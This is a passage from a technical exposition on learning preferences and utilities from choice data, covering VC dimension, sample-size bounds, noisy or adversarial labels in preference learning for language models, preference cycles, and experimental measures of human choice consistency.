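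- An exhaustive experiment: the options in the questions come as close as we like to every possible option, and the experimenter eventually asks about every pair of them.

At each stage, the learner can pick any preference that fits the observed choices, and the picks will converge to the same limit. Roughly, this means that if the true preference ranks x strictly above y, then from some stage on, the learner's preference will too.

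The proof starts from the fact that each answer can only shrink the set of preferences that still fit. Because the class is closed, at least one preference fits all the answers. If two did, local strictness would give a pair of options on which they strictly disagree, and the experiment would eventually include a pair close enough to that one to rule out one of the two preferences.

The reason the class has to be closed is less obvious. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and Bob always prefers the larger number. Alice asks about more and more pairs but never about 0 itself. Consider a V-shaped utility function that starts at 1, falls to 0 at some small number, then rises in a straight line back to 1. If the smallest number Alice has asked about is 0.1, a V with its lowest point at 0.05 fits all of Bob's answers, yet it ranks 0 as highly as 1. Asking about smaller numbers rules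 out this V, but one with its lowest point closer to 0 still fits.

As the V narrows, the preferences converge to one that ranks the positive numbers correctly but is indifferent between 0 and everything else. Each V satisfies local strictness, but the limit does not, because it ranks 0 at least as high as 0.5 yet ranks no number near 0 strictly above any number near 0.5. The class of locally strict preferences is therefore not closed, and Alice may never learn how Bob ranks 0. This happens because each V has to fit only finitely many answers. If Alice could see infinitely many at once, continuity would settle the ranking of 0.

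An expected-utility function can't contain a narrow V, because it changes at a constant rate as probability moves from one outcome to another. To show that expected utility meets the conditions, Chambers and colleagues describe each preference by utilities that sum to 0 and whose squares sum to 1. Complete indifference can't meet both requirements, but any limit of utilities that meet them also does, so the class of non-constant expected-utility preferences is closed. These preferences are also locally strict, as noted earlier.

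An exhaustive experiment with four outcomes and probabilities in steps of 10% has 286 lotteries and 40,755 pairs to compare. With steps of 1%, there are about 15.6 billion pairs, and the steps must keep shrinking. Chambers and colleagues point out that for expected utility the lotteries can all come from a small region, such as those that give every outcome a chance between 24% and 26%, because preferences there determine preferences everywhere else. But their theorem for error-free answers doesn't specify how many questions are enough.

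### The VC dimension of expected utility

The number of choices needed depends on how flexible the theory is. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of questions for which the theory can fit any combination of answers. For expected utility over lotteries with d outcomes, it is d − 1.

To see why, we can write each question as a list of differences between the probabilities in its two lotteries. For X against a 40% chance of Z, the differences for W, X, Y and Z are −0.6, 1, 0 and −0.4. The differences add up to zero for every question, so any three of these four determine the fourth. Questions about d outcomes are therefore points in a space of d − 1 dimensions. The gap in expected utility is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its outcome's utility. A utility function thus divides the space into two halves with a flat boundary through the origin, and the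 chooser takes the first lottery in one half and the second lottery in the other.

Suppose the learner has d − 1 questions, and no list of differences is a weighted sum of the others. Then the learner can fit any set of answers by setting the gap in each question to +1 or −1 to match the answer and solving the d − 1 equations for the utilities.

With d questions, there are more lists than dimensions, so some weights, not all zero, make the weighted sum of the lists zero. A chooser could take the first lottery wherever the weight is positive and the second wherever it is negative. If an expected-utility function explained these choices, every gap with a non-zero weight would add a positive amount to the weighted sum of the gaps, which must be zero. So at least one pattern of answers fits no expected-utility function.

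The running example has four outcomes, so its VC dimension is 3. The three questions compare X with a 40% chance of Z, Y with a coin toss between X and Z, and a 65% chance of Z with Y. Only one pattern of answers contradicted the theory, the one in which the teacher takes the first option each time, and only because the learner already knew that Z was better than W. Without that knowledge, utilities of 1 for W, 0.65 for X, 0.34 for Y and 0 for Z fit that pattern. So unless the tester also asks about W and Z, no answers to these three questions can violate the theory. With a fourth question, at most 14 of the 16 possible patterns can fit. Knowing from the start that Z is better than W lowers the VC dimension from 3 to 2.

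### Why more flexible theories need more data

In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) motivate the VC dimension with the example of a theorist who wants to publish evidence for a theory and an editor who suspects that the theorist chose questions on which the theory couldn't fail. If the number of questions exceeds the VC dimension, the editor knows that some answers would have refuted the theory.

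They study choices between bets whose payoffs depend on the state of the world, such as rain or sun. The chooser's beliefs are unknown, but utility is simply the amount of money. Under expected utility, the beliefs are ordinary probabilities. Basu and Echenique compare this with two looser theories, which economists developed because many people prefer known odds to unknown ones:

- In Choquet expected utility, beliefs need not add up. Someone may give rain a weight of 0.3 and sun a weight of 0.3, though one of them is certain to happen.
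- In max–min expected utility, the chooser has a whole set of probability distributions in mind and judges each bet by the one that makes it look worst.

Basu and Echenique give the VC dimension of expected utility as the number of states, but it is one lower. Their proof uses, for each of n states, a choice between a prize paid only in that state and 1/n of the prize for sure. Nobody can turn down all n bets, because every state would then have a probability below 1/n and the probabilities would add up to less than 1. The correction makes little difference to the comparison with Choquet expected utility. With 10 states, the VC dimension is 9 for expected utility and at least 252 for Choquet expected utility. With 20 states, it is 19 for expected utility and more than 180,000 for Choquet expected utility.

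The figure of 252 is the number of ways to pick five states out of ten. For each group of five, the questionnaire offers a bet that wins half a unit if one of those states occurs and loses half a unit otherwise. Someone with Choquet beliefs accepts the bet if the group's weight is at least one half. The weights of different groups of five can vary independently, so the theory can fit any combination of acceptances and refusals. Ordinary probabilities can fit far fewer combinations, because the probabilities of the ten states determine the probability of every group.

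With three or more states, max–min expected utility has an infinite VC dimension. The bets that a person with these preferences accepts can form almost any convex region that includes all the bets without losses. An experimenter can arrange any number of bets along a curve so that, whichever ones the person accepts, some such region includes exactly those. The editor then can't be reassured by a sample of any size, unless the theorist first restricts the theory, for example by limiting how many distributions it takes to describe the person's set of distributions. The number of parameters in a theory is not a reliable guide to its VC dimension, because some theories with a single parameter have an infinite one.

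### A sample size for 95% accuracy

The VC dimension also limits how many random questions a learner needs to predict new answers. Suppose the questions come independently from a fixed source, and the learner picks any utility function that fits all the answers. We want to be 95% confident that this function will predict at least 95% of the teacher's answers to new questions from the same source.

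If a utility function mispredicts more than 5% of questions, its chance of correctly predicting the answers to 59 randomly chosen ones is below 0.95⁵⁹, which is less than 5%. But there are infinitely many wrong utility functions, and one of them might match all 59 answers by luck. A low VC dimension reduces this risk by limiting how many different patterns of answers the functions can produce.

*Seer* (2026) quotes an explicit formula that John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues published in 1993. If V is the VC dimension (2 or more), ε the error rate we will tolerate and δ the chance of exceeding it, then

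m = [ln(V/((V − 1)δ)) + 2V·ln(6/ε)] / [ε(1 − √ε)]

random questions are enough. For four outcomes, V is 3. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the numerator is 3.40 + 28.72 and the denominator is 0.0388, which gives 828 questions.

| Theory | VC dimension | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, three outcomes | 2 | 589 |
| Expected utility, four outcomes | 3 | 828 |
| Expected utility, ten outcomes | 9 | about 2,300 |
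| Expected utility, 100 outcomes | 99 | about 24,500 |
| Choquet expected utility, ten states | at least 252 | at least 62,000 |

These numbers hold for any source of questions and any utility function that fits the answers, so they can be far higher than a particular case requires. With three outcomes, only one utility is unknown once the learner has fixed the scale. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, show that the learner then has to rule out errors in only two directions. This takes ln(2/δ)/ε questions, which is 74 instead of 589. The calculation is the same as for the emergency doctor's treatment threshold.

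With four or more outcomes, the learner's choice among the fitting utility functions matters. Basu and Echenique state that the number of questions grows in proportion to (V + ln(1/δ))/ε whatever the learning rule. No rule can achieve a better growth rate in general. But Kontorovich and Larsen prove that, for some sources of questions, an unlucky choice does worse by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

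A better rule is to pick the utility function whose smallest margin is largest, as the linear program for testing a record does. With W at 0 and Z at 1, that program has three unknowns, u(X), u(Y) and the margin, so three of the answers are normally enough to determine its solution, and the others agree with it. A record of 373 answers contains about 8.6 million sets of three. For any one set, the chance that its solution has an error rate above 5% but still predicts the other 370 answers correctly is below 0.95³⁷⁰. Multiplying this by the number of sets limits the chance that the rule's error rate exceeds 5% to about 4.9%, so 373 questions are enough, less than half of 828. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) proves that a close relative of this rule, the support vector machine, achieves the best possible growth rate in the number of examples needed.

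### Random questions and chosen questions

A learner that chooses its own questions needs far fewer than one that uses random questions. With four outcomes, bisection measures every utility to within 0.01 in 18 questions, while 95% accuracy takes 828 random questions. With 100 outcomes, the figures are 834 and about 24,500.

In an intermediate method, questions arrive at random but the learner chooses which ones the teacher answers. Suppose each question offers X or a chance of Z, with the chance drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the teacher has already taken X over a 40% chance of Z, the learner can skip a question with a 30% chance. A passive learner needs 369 random questions to measure u(X) to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. A learner that skips every question whose answer it can deduce gets the same information from about 12 answers on average, for Teacher A or Teacher B, compared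 with seven for bisection.

*Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) compares all three methods for choices between plans that pay different amounts over T periods. If each period can have any weight, the VC dimension is at least T − 1. If one discount factor determines all the weights, the VC dimension grows only as the logarithm of T. For 1,025 periods, that is between 10 and 13 instead of at least 1,024. If the learner can choose every question, it can find the discount factor by bisection, and the number of questions doesn't depend on T. Chase and Prasad conclude that this method suits experiments in which the analyst questions the subject in real time. For the other methods, a similar reduction is possible with lotteries if the learner assumes a formula for utility, such as a power of the reward, but more data won't correct the error if the formula is wrong.

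Sometimes the learner can choose only one side of the comparison. In *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, Teh and Goldberg (2026) consider an AI developer that sends each request to a randomly chosen version of its system. Each stakeholder, such as a regulator or customer, scores the versions and accepts a mixture of them if its expected score meets that stakeholder's standard. The developer can learn these scores and standards only by proposing mixtures. For m versions and scores in steps of ε, a routine from earlier work by Choo and colleagues recovers one stakeholder's scores and standard with a number of questions proportional to m·ln(1/ε). The number of questions bisection needs grows at roughly the same rate. The scores must lie on a known grid because a finite number of yes-or-no answers can't determine an arbitrary number exactly.

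### When preferences converge but utilities do not

A learner whose preferences converge on the teacher's can still end up with the wrong utilities, for example if it divides them by larger and larger numbers. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers and colleagues show that fixing the scale doesn't always prevent this. Suppose the learner requires only that the squares of the utilities add up to 1. Utilities of 0.494, 0.499, 0.502 and 0.504 for W, X, Y and Z meet this requirement. Before rounding, they represent Teacher B's preferences exactly, because they are B's utilities divided by 100, with a constant added. With larger divisors, all four approach 0.5. Also requiring the utilities to add up to 0 would prevent this.

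A more natural remedy is to use amounts of money between a and b as the outcomes. Suppose the chooser prefers more money to less, and the learner considers only preferences with this property. Then a is the worst outcome and b the best under every preference considered, so the learner can always set u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1. Chambers and colleagues prove that under these conditions, if the preferences converge, the utility functions do too. When the odds are unknown and the chooser maximises subjective expected utility, the estimated beliefs also converge.

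The proof uses the standard gamble. Suppose the learner's estimates of the utility of 50 points approached 0.6 when the true value was 0.5. Each estimate implies indifference between 50 points and a gamble that gives b with probability equal to the estimate. In the limit, the chooser would have to be indifferent between 50 points and a 60% chance of b. This is a contradiction, because the chooser is indifferent between 50 points and a 50% chance of b, and strictly prefers a 60% chance to a 50% chance.

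Chambers and colleagues also construct a series of finite experiments that makes the preferences converge. This part of the result assumes that subjects can report ties, but a record with one answer per question doesn't show them.

### Predicting choices and knowing utilities

A learner can predict choices well without knowing the utilities. Suppose that 99% of the random questions are about sure outcomes and 1% offer a choice between X and a chance of Z, with the probability of Z drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A learner that gave Teacher B the utilities of Teacher A would be wrong about X only when the chance of Z was between 25% and 50%, which happens in 0.25% of all questions. After 828 questions, there is a 13% chance that none has revealed the mistake. The learner could then predict 99.75% of B's answers to questions from the same source, but it would be wrong every time B was offered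 a choice between X and a 40% chance of Z.

Precise utilities don't guarantee good predictions either. Seven bisection questions narrow B's utility for X to between 0.5 and 0.508, and the learner might use the midpoint, 0.504. If every later question offers X against a 50.2% chance of Z, the learner will predict that B takes X, but B will always take the gamble. The two options differ by only 0.002 in expected utility for B, so B would lose very little if someone acted on the wrong prediction.

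The contrast is greatest when rewards can take any value from 0 to 100 points. Suppose the learner knows that utility rises with the reward and that its slope never exceeds 0.02 per point, which is true of Teacher A but not of Teacher B near zero. Bisection at each whole number of points from 1 to 99 then takes 693 questions and gives the utility of every reward to within 0.02. But no number of random questions can guarantee 95% accuracy for every possible source of questions. For example, a questionnaire might offer 10 points for certain or a 10% chance of 100, then 20 points or a 20% chance of 100, and so on up to 90. The utility of each amount can be slightly above or below the matching probability under the learner's assumptions, so all 512 patterns of answers are possible. With smaller steps, a questionnaire of any length can allow every pattern of answers. The VC dimension is therefore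 infinite, and a theorem that Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 rules out any such guarantee.

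## What share of the answers must be consistent

The sample sizes for error-free answers assume that every answer follows the teacher's utility function. If only a share s of the answers does, no single value of s is high enough for every teacher, because the required share depends on how the teacher gives the other answers. If those are coin flips, any share above zero works, given enough answers. If they always go against the teacher's preference, the share must exceed one half. If they are concentrated on one kind of question, even 95% can be too low.

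Here s counts the answers that the teacher gives by following its true utility function, which may not be the function that best fits the record. Answers chosen by coin flip don't count towards s, even if they happen to agree with the true function.

### When the other answers are coin flips

A coin flip picks the preferred option half the time, so each answer is right with probability s + (1 − s)/2, or (1 + s)/2. This is above one half whenever s is above zero, so the learner can repeat a question and go with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. It puts the chance that the majority misleads the learner after n repeats at no more than e^(−ns²/2), so

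n = 2 ln(1/δ)/s²

repeats are enough to bring that chance down to δ. The bound is cautious. The last column of the table gives the number of repeats that an exact calculation requires for 95% confidence.

| Share s | Answers that are right | Repeats by Hoeffding's bound | Repeats by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 24 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 600 | about 270 |

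Bisection needs seven right answers in a row to measure u(X) to within 0.01. To be 95% confident that all seven are right, the learner can allow each a 0.7% chance of error. By Hoeffding's bound, that requires asking each question 16 times when s is 0.8, for a total of 112 answers. When s is 0.1, the total is about 6,900 answers.

This is the constant tremble again, with a rate ε that machine-learning researchers usually call the flip rate. Half of the coin flips are reversals, so ε = (1 − s)/2 and s = 1 − 2ε. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning from comparisons, proves that independent flips multiply the expected update by 1 − 2ε, or s, without reducing the variance of each label, so the number of answers needed grows as 1/s².

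Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, find the same dependence when language models learn from comparisons between two responses. If the model's internal representation separates the two kinds of example well, its error on new comparisons stays near zero until the flip rate ε nears one half, then rises roughly linearly towards 50%. Im and Li saw this pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements, and accuracy held up to higher flip rates on the set that the model separated better. The number of comparisons needed to keep the error near zero grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from logarithmic factors. At a flip rate of 25%, roughly what some researchers have estimated for one popular dataset, the formula implies four times as many comparisons as with clean labels.

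When the number of answers is fixed, reversing some of them at random can substantially worsen a model trained on them. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, randomly reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of 19,852 comparisons. They then trained a small language model on the result using direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that adjusts the model to favour the preferred responses. A second model judged its responses against those of a model trained on the original labels. The win rate of the model trained on reversed labels fell from 45.9% with 10% reversed to 34.5% with 30% reversed, where 50% would mean the two models were equally good.

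Luo and colleagues' method gives less weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts, and it won 53% to 55% of the time at all three flip rates. Undoing the flips can't explain all of this gain, because the method also won 52.8% of the time without any flips.

A pattern may also survive noise but take more comparisons to appear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the logit formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend kept the same mathematical form, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts that noise increases the number of comparisons needed for the trend to appear.

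### When the other answers oppose the preference

If the teacher deliberately reverses the remaining answers, each answer is right with probability s. If s is above one half, the majority answer still reveals the preference. If s is exactly one half, the answers contain no information, and if it is lower, the majority answer is wrong.

The advantage over chance is now 2s − 1 instead of s, so the number of repeats needed becomes 2 ln(1/δ)/(2s − 1)². For 95% confidence, that is 17 repeats when s is 0.8, 150 when it is 0.6 and 600 when it is 0.55. When s is one half, the advantage is zero and no number of repeats is enough, although 24 were enough when the other answers were coin flips.

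This limit of one half depends on the learner knowing nothing else. A learner who already knows that the teacher prefers Z to W can ask about that pair. If the teacher usually chooses W, and reversals are equally common on every question, the learner can reverse the majority answer on every other question. A teacher who chooses against its own preference 90% of the time is then as informative as one who follows it 90% of the time.

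Knowing who gave each answer helps too. Suppose ten people share Teacher B's utilities, but four of them always answer the wrong way. The learner can soon separate them into two groups that always disagree, and reverse the answers of one group. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each worker a reliability β between −1 and 1, which multiplies the difference in reward in the logit formula. A worker with a β of 1 follows the usual logit model, one with a β of 0 answers at random, and one with a β of −1 is an adversary. The method alternates between estimating the rewards and the reliabilities, and doesn't need any questions whose right answers are known in advance. In the paper's experiments, it held up well against large numbers of random and adversarial workers.

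But the formula gives the same probabilities if every reward and every β changes sign, so the data can separate the two groups but can't show which one is honest. To identify the honest group, the learner has to assume that honest workers are in the majority, or know the right answer to at least one question.

### When errors gather on one kind of question

Suppose Teacher A follows a utility of 0.25 for X when choosing between two gambles, but overvalues certainty. When choosing between X for sure and a chance of Z, A takes X whenever that chance is below 50%. One fifth of the learner's questions are of this kind, with the chance of Z drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. The rest compare sure outcomes, and A answers those correctly.

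Teacher A errs only when the chance of Z is between 25% and 50%, which is a quarter of one fifth of the questions, or 5%. The other 95% of the answers follow A's true utility function. But a utility function with u(X) = 0.5, Teacher B's value, fits every answer. The answers therefore contain no contradiction from which the learner could detect A's errors, and more questions of the same kinds won't produce one.

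Gambles without a sure option would expose the problem but might not solve it. Suppose every question is about X and Z, and in 40% of them the learner halves all the chances, offering for example a 50% chance of X against a 20% chance of Z. A answers these correctly. The true value of 0.25 now agrees with 85% of the answers, while 0.5 agrees with 90%, so a learner who looks for the fewest disagreements will choose 0.5. A learner who halved the chances in 60% of the questions would choose 0.25 instead, so the estimate depends on which kind of question is more common. It is better to fit the two kinds separately and compare the results. If the estimates were 0.5 and 0.25, the learner would know that some errors are systematic, but not which kind of question to trust.

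Luo and colleagues note that if the flips fall exactly on the comparisons where the true preference and some other preference disagree, the labels follow the other preference. They also simulated flip rates from 10% to 40% and measured the angle between the estimated and true directions of preference. An ordinary logit fit was off by about 9 degrees with correct labels, about 22 degrees when the flips were random, and 34 degrees when they depended on an irrelevant feature of the options. Their method for finding unreliable labels reduced the 34 degrees only to 32, because it starts from the ordinary fit, which the flips have already biased.

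For this reason, an average flip rate can be misleading. Im and Li suggest that their guarantee also applies when the flip rate varies between comparisons, with the average in place of ε. That is plausible if the variation is unrelated to the content of the comparisons. Teacher A's average flip rate is only 5%, but all of the flips push u(X) in the same direction.

A high share of consistent answers limits the error in predicting answers, but it limits the error in a utility only if enough of the questions depend on that utility. If the true utility function disagrees with 5% of the answers, the function with the fewest disagreements also disagrees with at most 5%, so the two functions differ on at most 10% of the questions in the record. Suppose every question offers X against a chance of Z drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Moving u(X) by 0.01 then changes the predicted answer to only 1% of the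 questions. In the worst case, 99.5% of the answers must be consistent with the true function for the learner to be sure of u(X) to within 0.01, however many questions it asks.

Sometimes the learner can turn systematic errors into coin flips. Suppose a teacher takes the first option listed 60% of the time without reading the question. If the learner always lists the sure option first, the teacher will take it at least 60% of the time even when the gamble is better, and the majority answer will be wrong. If the learner shuffles the order, the careless answers become coin flips, s is 0.4, and 38 repeats are enough. Similarly, in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, position bias leaves the expected update unchanged and only makes it more variable, as long as the order of presentation doesn't depend on the actions under comparison.

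### A condition on every question

The estimator in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* picks the preference that disagrees with the fewest answers. Chambers and colleagues prove that it converges in probability to the true preference if the chooser is more likely to take the better option than the worse one in every question that isn't a tie. A teacher with s = 0.1 whose other answers are coin flips meets this condition, with a 55% chance of being right on each question. Teacher A doesn't meet it, despite being right 95% of the time on average, because they are always wrong on certain questions.

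The estimator needs no formula for the errors. The other conditions resemble those for error-free answers, except that the learner must draw the options at random from a distribution that covers the whole range and almost never produces a tie.

The proof compares the true preference with any other preference. Wherever the two disagree, the chooser's answer is more likely to match the true one. Local strictness ensures that they disagree over a region of questions, so randomly drawn questions will keep falling there. The true preference therefore has the highest expected share of matching answers. Because the class is closed, the observed share approaches the expected share for all preferences at once, so no other preference can match more answers by luck indefinitely.

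A second theorem gives a rate for classes with a finite VC dimension. Let r(η) be the smallest drop in expected agreement from replacing the true preference with one at a distance of at least η. The number of answers needed for an error below η, with probability 1 − δ, then grows no faster than

(1/r(η)²) ln(1/δ).

When the errors are coin flips, the drop equals s times the share of questions on which the two preferences disagree, so the factor 1/s² appears again.

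For expected utility over d outcomes, with lotteries drawn uniformly, Chambers and colleagues derive a bound from this that grows as 1/η^(8(d−1)+4k). The exponent k describes how quickly the chooser's accuracy falls toward that of a coin flip as two lotteries approach a tie. It is 0 for a constant tremble and 1 for errors like those of the logit model. With four outcomes and a constant tremble, halving η multiplies the bound by 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

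The constants in the proof are also large. With four outcomes and 90% of answers right, they give about 133 million random questions for 95% confidence of predicting the preferred option at least 95% of the time. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a direct count is far less discouraging. Suppose the learner considers only utilities that are multiples of 0.01, which leaves 4,851 possible pairs of values for X and Y, and suppose the true pair is one of them. If a wrong pair mispredicts at least 5% of questions, the chance that it matches n random answers at least as well as the true pair is no more than

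(0.95 + 0.05√(1 − s²))ⁿ.

Multiplying by the number of wrong pairs limits the chance that any of them wins.

| Share s | Answers that are right | Random questions for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 224 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 569 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1,709 |
| 0.1 | 55% | about 45,800 |

In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers and colleagues prove a similar result for utilities instead of preferences. A chooser picks between bets that pay different amounts in each of d states of the world. A bet's utility is the amount that would be just as good as the bet if it were paid in every state. The learner picks the utility function that matches the most choices. If the functions can't be too steep and the VC dimension is finite, the error after n choices shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/(2d)). With two states, halving the error may take 16 times as many choices.

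This theorem requires the probability of a right answer to stay above one half by some fixed margin. Varying attention shows why the margin is needed. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a chooser whose sensitivity to a difference in reward depends on how much attention he or she pays. If attention can be arbitrarily low, no fixed number of answers guarantees that the learner will find out which option is better. An almost even split may mean that the options are nearly equal, or that one is much better and the chooser barely looked. For small differences, the information in an answer grows as the square of attention, so an answer at 80% attention gives as much information as 64 answers at 10%. A few careful answers can therefore be better than repeating a question to a bored chooser.

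### Why the best-fitting share is too high

The true utility function is usually unknown, so the learner can only count how many answers agree with the best-fitting function. This count is never lower than the count for the true function, because the true function is one of the candidates. When there are few answers, it is often much higher, because some other function happens to match a few of the mistakes.

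Someone who tosses a coin for every answer shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each question offers a choice between X and a chance of Z, and the chance varies from question to question. Any utility function chosen in advance will agree with half of the answers on average. But if the learner chooses u(X) after seeing the answers, the best-fitting value agrees with about 71% of them on average when there are 10 questions, 57% when there are 100 and 52% when there are 1,000. The excess over half is larger when more utilities are unknown, which is why a coin-tosser so often passed the three-question test about X, Y and Z.

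One remedy is to fit the utility function to half of the answers and count how many of the other half it predicts. Another is to ask every question twice. If the errors are coin flips, the two answers agree with probability (1 + s²)/2 whatever the utilities are, so the learner can work out s before estimating any utilities. The probability is 82% when s is 0.8 and 62.5% when s is 0.5. But asking twice misses errors that the teacher repeats. Teacher A, who overvalues certainty, would give the same wrong answers both times and appear perfectly consistent.

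Even a learner who knew the utilities and the noise scale would struggle to tell which answers were flipped. Luo and colleagues consider a single answer whose label is flipped with probability 1/2, in addition to the usual logit noise. The best possible guess about whether a flip occurred is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^(|Δ|/σ)), where Δ is the gap in expected utility. If the teacher would pick the better option 73% of the time without flips, the guess is wrong 27% of the time. Estimating the utilities is easier than finding the flipped answers, because it only requires the right answers to outweigh the wrong ones.

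### Answers that go round in circles

Some inconsistencies persist however often the learner repeats the questions. Suppose a teacher always chooses Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, and chooses any of the three over W. No utilities can fit the cycle of X, Y and Z.

A small experiment in 2022 tested a logit fit on this kind of data by training a neural network to score the items in an ordered list from pairwise comparisons alone. When 10% of the choices were random, the network still recovered the order, as expected with s at 0.9. When some of the preferences formed a cycle, it recovered a reasonable approximation of the order but gave the items near the cycle scores that were close together.

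The experimenter hoped to use this squashing to infer how close the items were in utility without asking about gambles. But the distances depend on the noise model, as they do with error rates for sure outcomes. With error-free comparisons, the network's scores rose in almost equal steps, although the comparisons contained no information about distances. A table with one score per item would have been enough for this task, though a network can make predictions about items that weren't in its training data.

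People who discussed the experiment compared two ways to deal with a cycle. The Hodge decomposition splits a set of comparisons into a part explained by differences in utility and a part made up of cycles. If each win counts as a difference of 1, the first part of the example gives W a utility of 0 and X, Y and Z a utility of 1 each, and the rest is a pure cycle. The other method finds the order that reverses the fewest answers. Reversing any one of the three answers in the cycle leaves a consistent order that keeps five of the six answers, so the learner has to choose arbitrarily among three orders. The Hodge decomposition avoids this choice by treating X, Y and Z as equally good, but it discards three preferences that the teacher expressed every time.

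The Hodge decomposition is also much easier to compute, because it only requires solving linear equations. Finding the order with the fewest reversals is NP-hard even when the learner has compared every pair, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Chambers and colleagues' estimator is at least as hard to compute, since choices between sure outcomes are a special case of choices between lotteries. It is still practical with few outcomes. For four outcomes whose best and worst are known, 1,000 questions divide the possible values of u(X) and u(Y) into at most 500,501 regions, and a computer can check them all.

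The logit fit is also easy to compute, but its result depends on how often the learner asks each question. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no scores fit the choice probabilities, the logit fit finds the closest probabilities that scores can produce. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the learner asks about the three pairs in the cycle equally often, X, Y and Z get equal scores. If it asks about X and Z only a tenth as often as each of the other two pairs, the fit predicts that the teacher will take Z over X about 99% of the time, though the teacher never does.

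Pukdee and colleagues also simulated choice probabilities that no set of scores could produce. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the learner's scores moved closer to the best-fitting scores, with the typical error falling from 0.25 to 0.07. But the average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when some set of scores could produce the probabilities.

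Cycles can also arise when every individual is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that three people are enough. If one ranks X above Y above Z, another Y above Z above X, and the third Z above X above Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No reward model can represent these majority preferences. If a learner pools the answers as though they came from one teacher, the best order agrees with only five ninths of them, or about 56%. Each person's own answers are 100% consistent, so the learner should check who gave which answers before treating the disagreement as noise.

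Another option is to model the cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences between language-model responses into a part that follows the logit model and a cyclic part that averages to zero across all alternatives. This split can represent choices that no set of scores can, and the computation needed for both parts still grows only in proportion to the number of responses. But the cyclic part is not a utility function and gives no best option, because whichever of X, Y and Z the learner picks, the teacher would rather have one of the other two.

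## How consistent people and language models are

No single share of consistent answers is enough for every teacher, but it helps to know what shares are realistic. Researchers measure consistency in three ways:

- Repeat consistency is how often a chooser gives the same answer when the same question comes up again.
- A record fits some utility function if one ranking of the options accounts for every choice. Each lottery counts as a separate item, so the ranking needn't obey the independence axiom.
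- A record fits expected utility if utilities for the outcomes, averaged by probability, account for every choice.

Someone can do well on one measure and badly on the next. The teacher whose choices among X, Y and Z always form the same cycle is perfectly consistent across repeats, but no ranking fits those choices. If someone makes the typical Allais choices every time, the choices fit a ranking of the four lotteries but not expected utility.

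### Repeating the same risky choice

Chen and Liu put the consistency of people's risky choices at about 75–85% on average, citing Hey's *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (2001), in which subjects answered the same set of questions five times. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn's *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (2024) gives a higher figure for Hey's experiment, an average of 89.8% between one round and the next. Hey found that the noise in subjects' answers faded with repetition for some and stayed high for others.

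The 75–85% range fits Spicer and colleagues' two experiments better. In one, 155 people chose between 47 pairs of gambles in each of four rounds, and their answers in any two rounds agreed 80.7% of the time on average. In the other, 28 people answered 72 questions 12 times over three days, and the average agreement was 76.0%. Spicer and colleagues also cite a rate of 79% from a 2012 experiment by Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur.

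These rates give a rough idea of s, the share of answers that follow the true utility function, if we assume as before that the other answers are coin flips.

| Experiment | Same answer twice | Implied s | Implied share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hey, successive rounds | 89.8% | 0.89 | 95% |
| Spicer and colleagues, four rounds | 80.7% | 0.78 | 89% |
| Glöckner and Pachur | 79% | 0.76 | 88% |
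| Spicer and colleagues, 12 rounds | 76.0% | 0.72 | 86% |

The values in the last two columns are probably too high, because they are based on the assumption that s is the same for every question. In the four-round experiment, people were more consistent when the gambles differed more in expected value. If s were 1 on half of the questions and 0.48 on the rest, answers would still agree about 81% of the time, but the average s would be 0.74 instead of 0.78. Any errors that people repeat every time would lower s further.

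Spicer and colleagues tested whether the questions that came just before affected people's answers by repeating some rounds in the same order and others in a different order. Changing the order made no difference. Answers became more consistent with experience, but they didn't come reliably closer to maximising either expected value or expected utility. In the four-round experiment, the best-fitting power functions had an average exponent of 0.54, close to Teacher B's 0.5, and they fitted later rounds about as well as earlier ones. People increasingly followed the simple rule of taking the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome.

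### Fitting a ranking and fitting expected utility

In 1994 John Hey and Chris Orme published an experiment in which 80 people answered 100 questions about pairs of gambles, then answered them again on another day. Hey and Orme fitted expected utility with normally distributed errors, along with several rival theories. Expected utility did no worse than any rival for about 39% of the people, and for many of the others the best rival was only slightly better.

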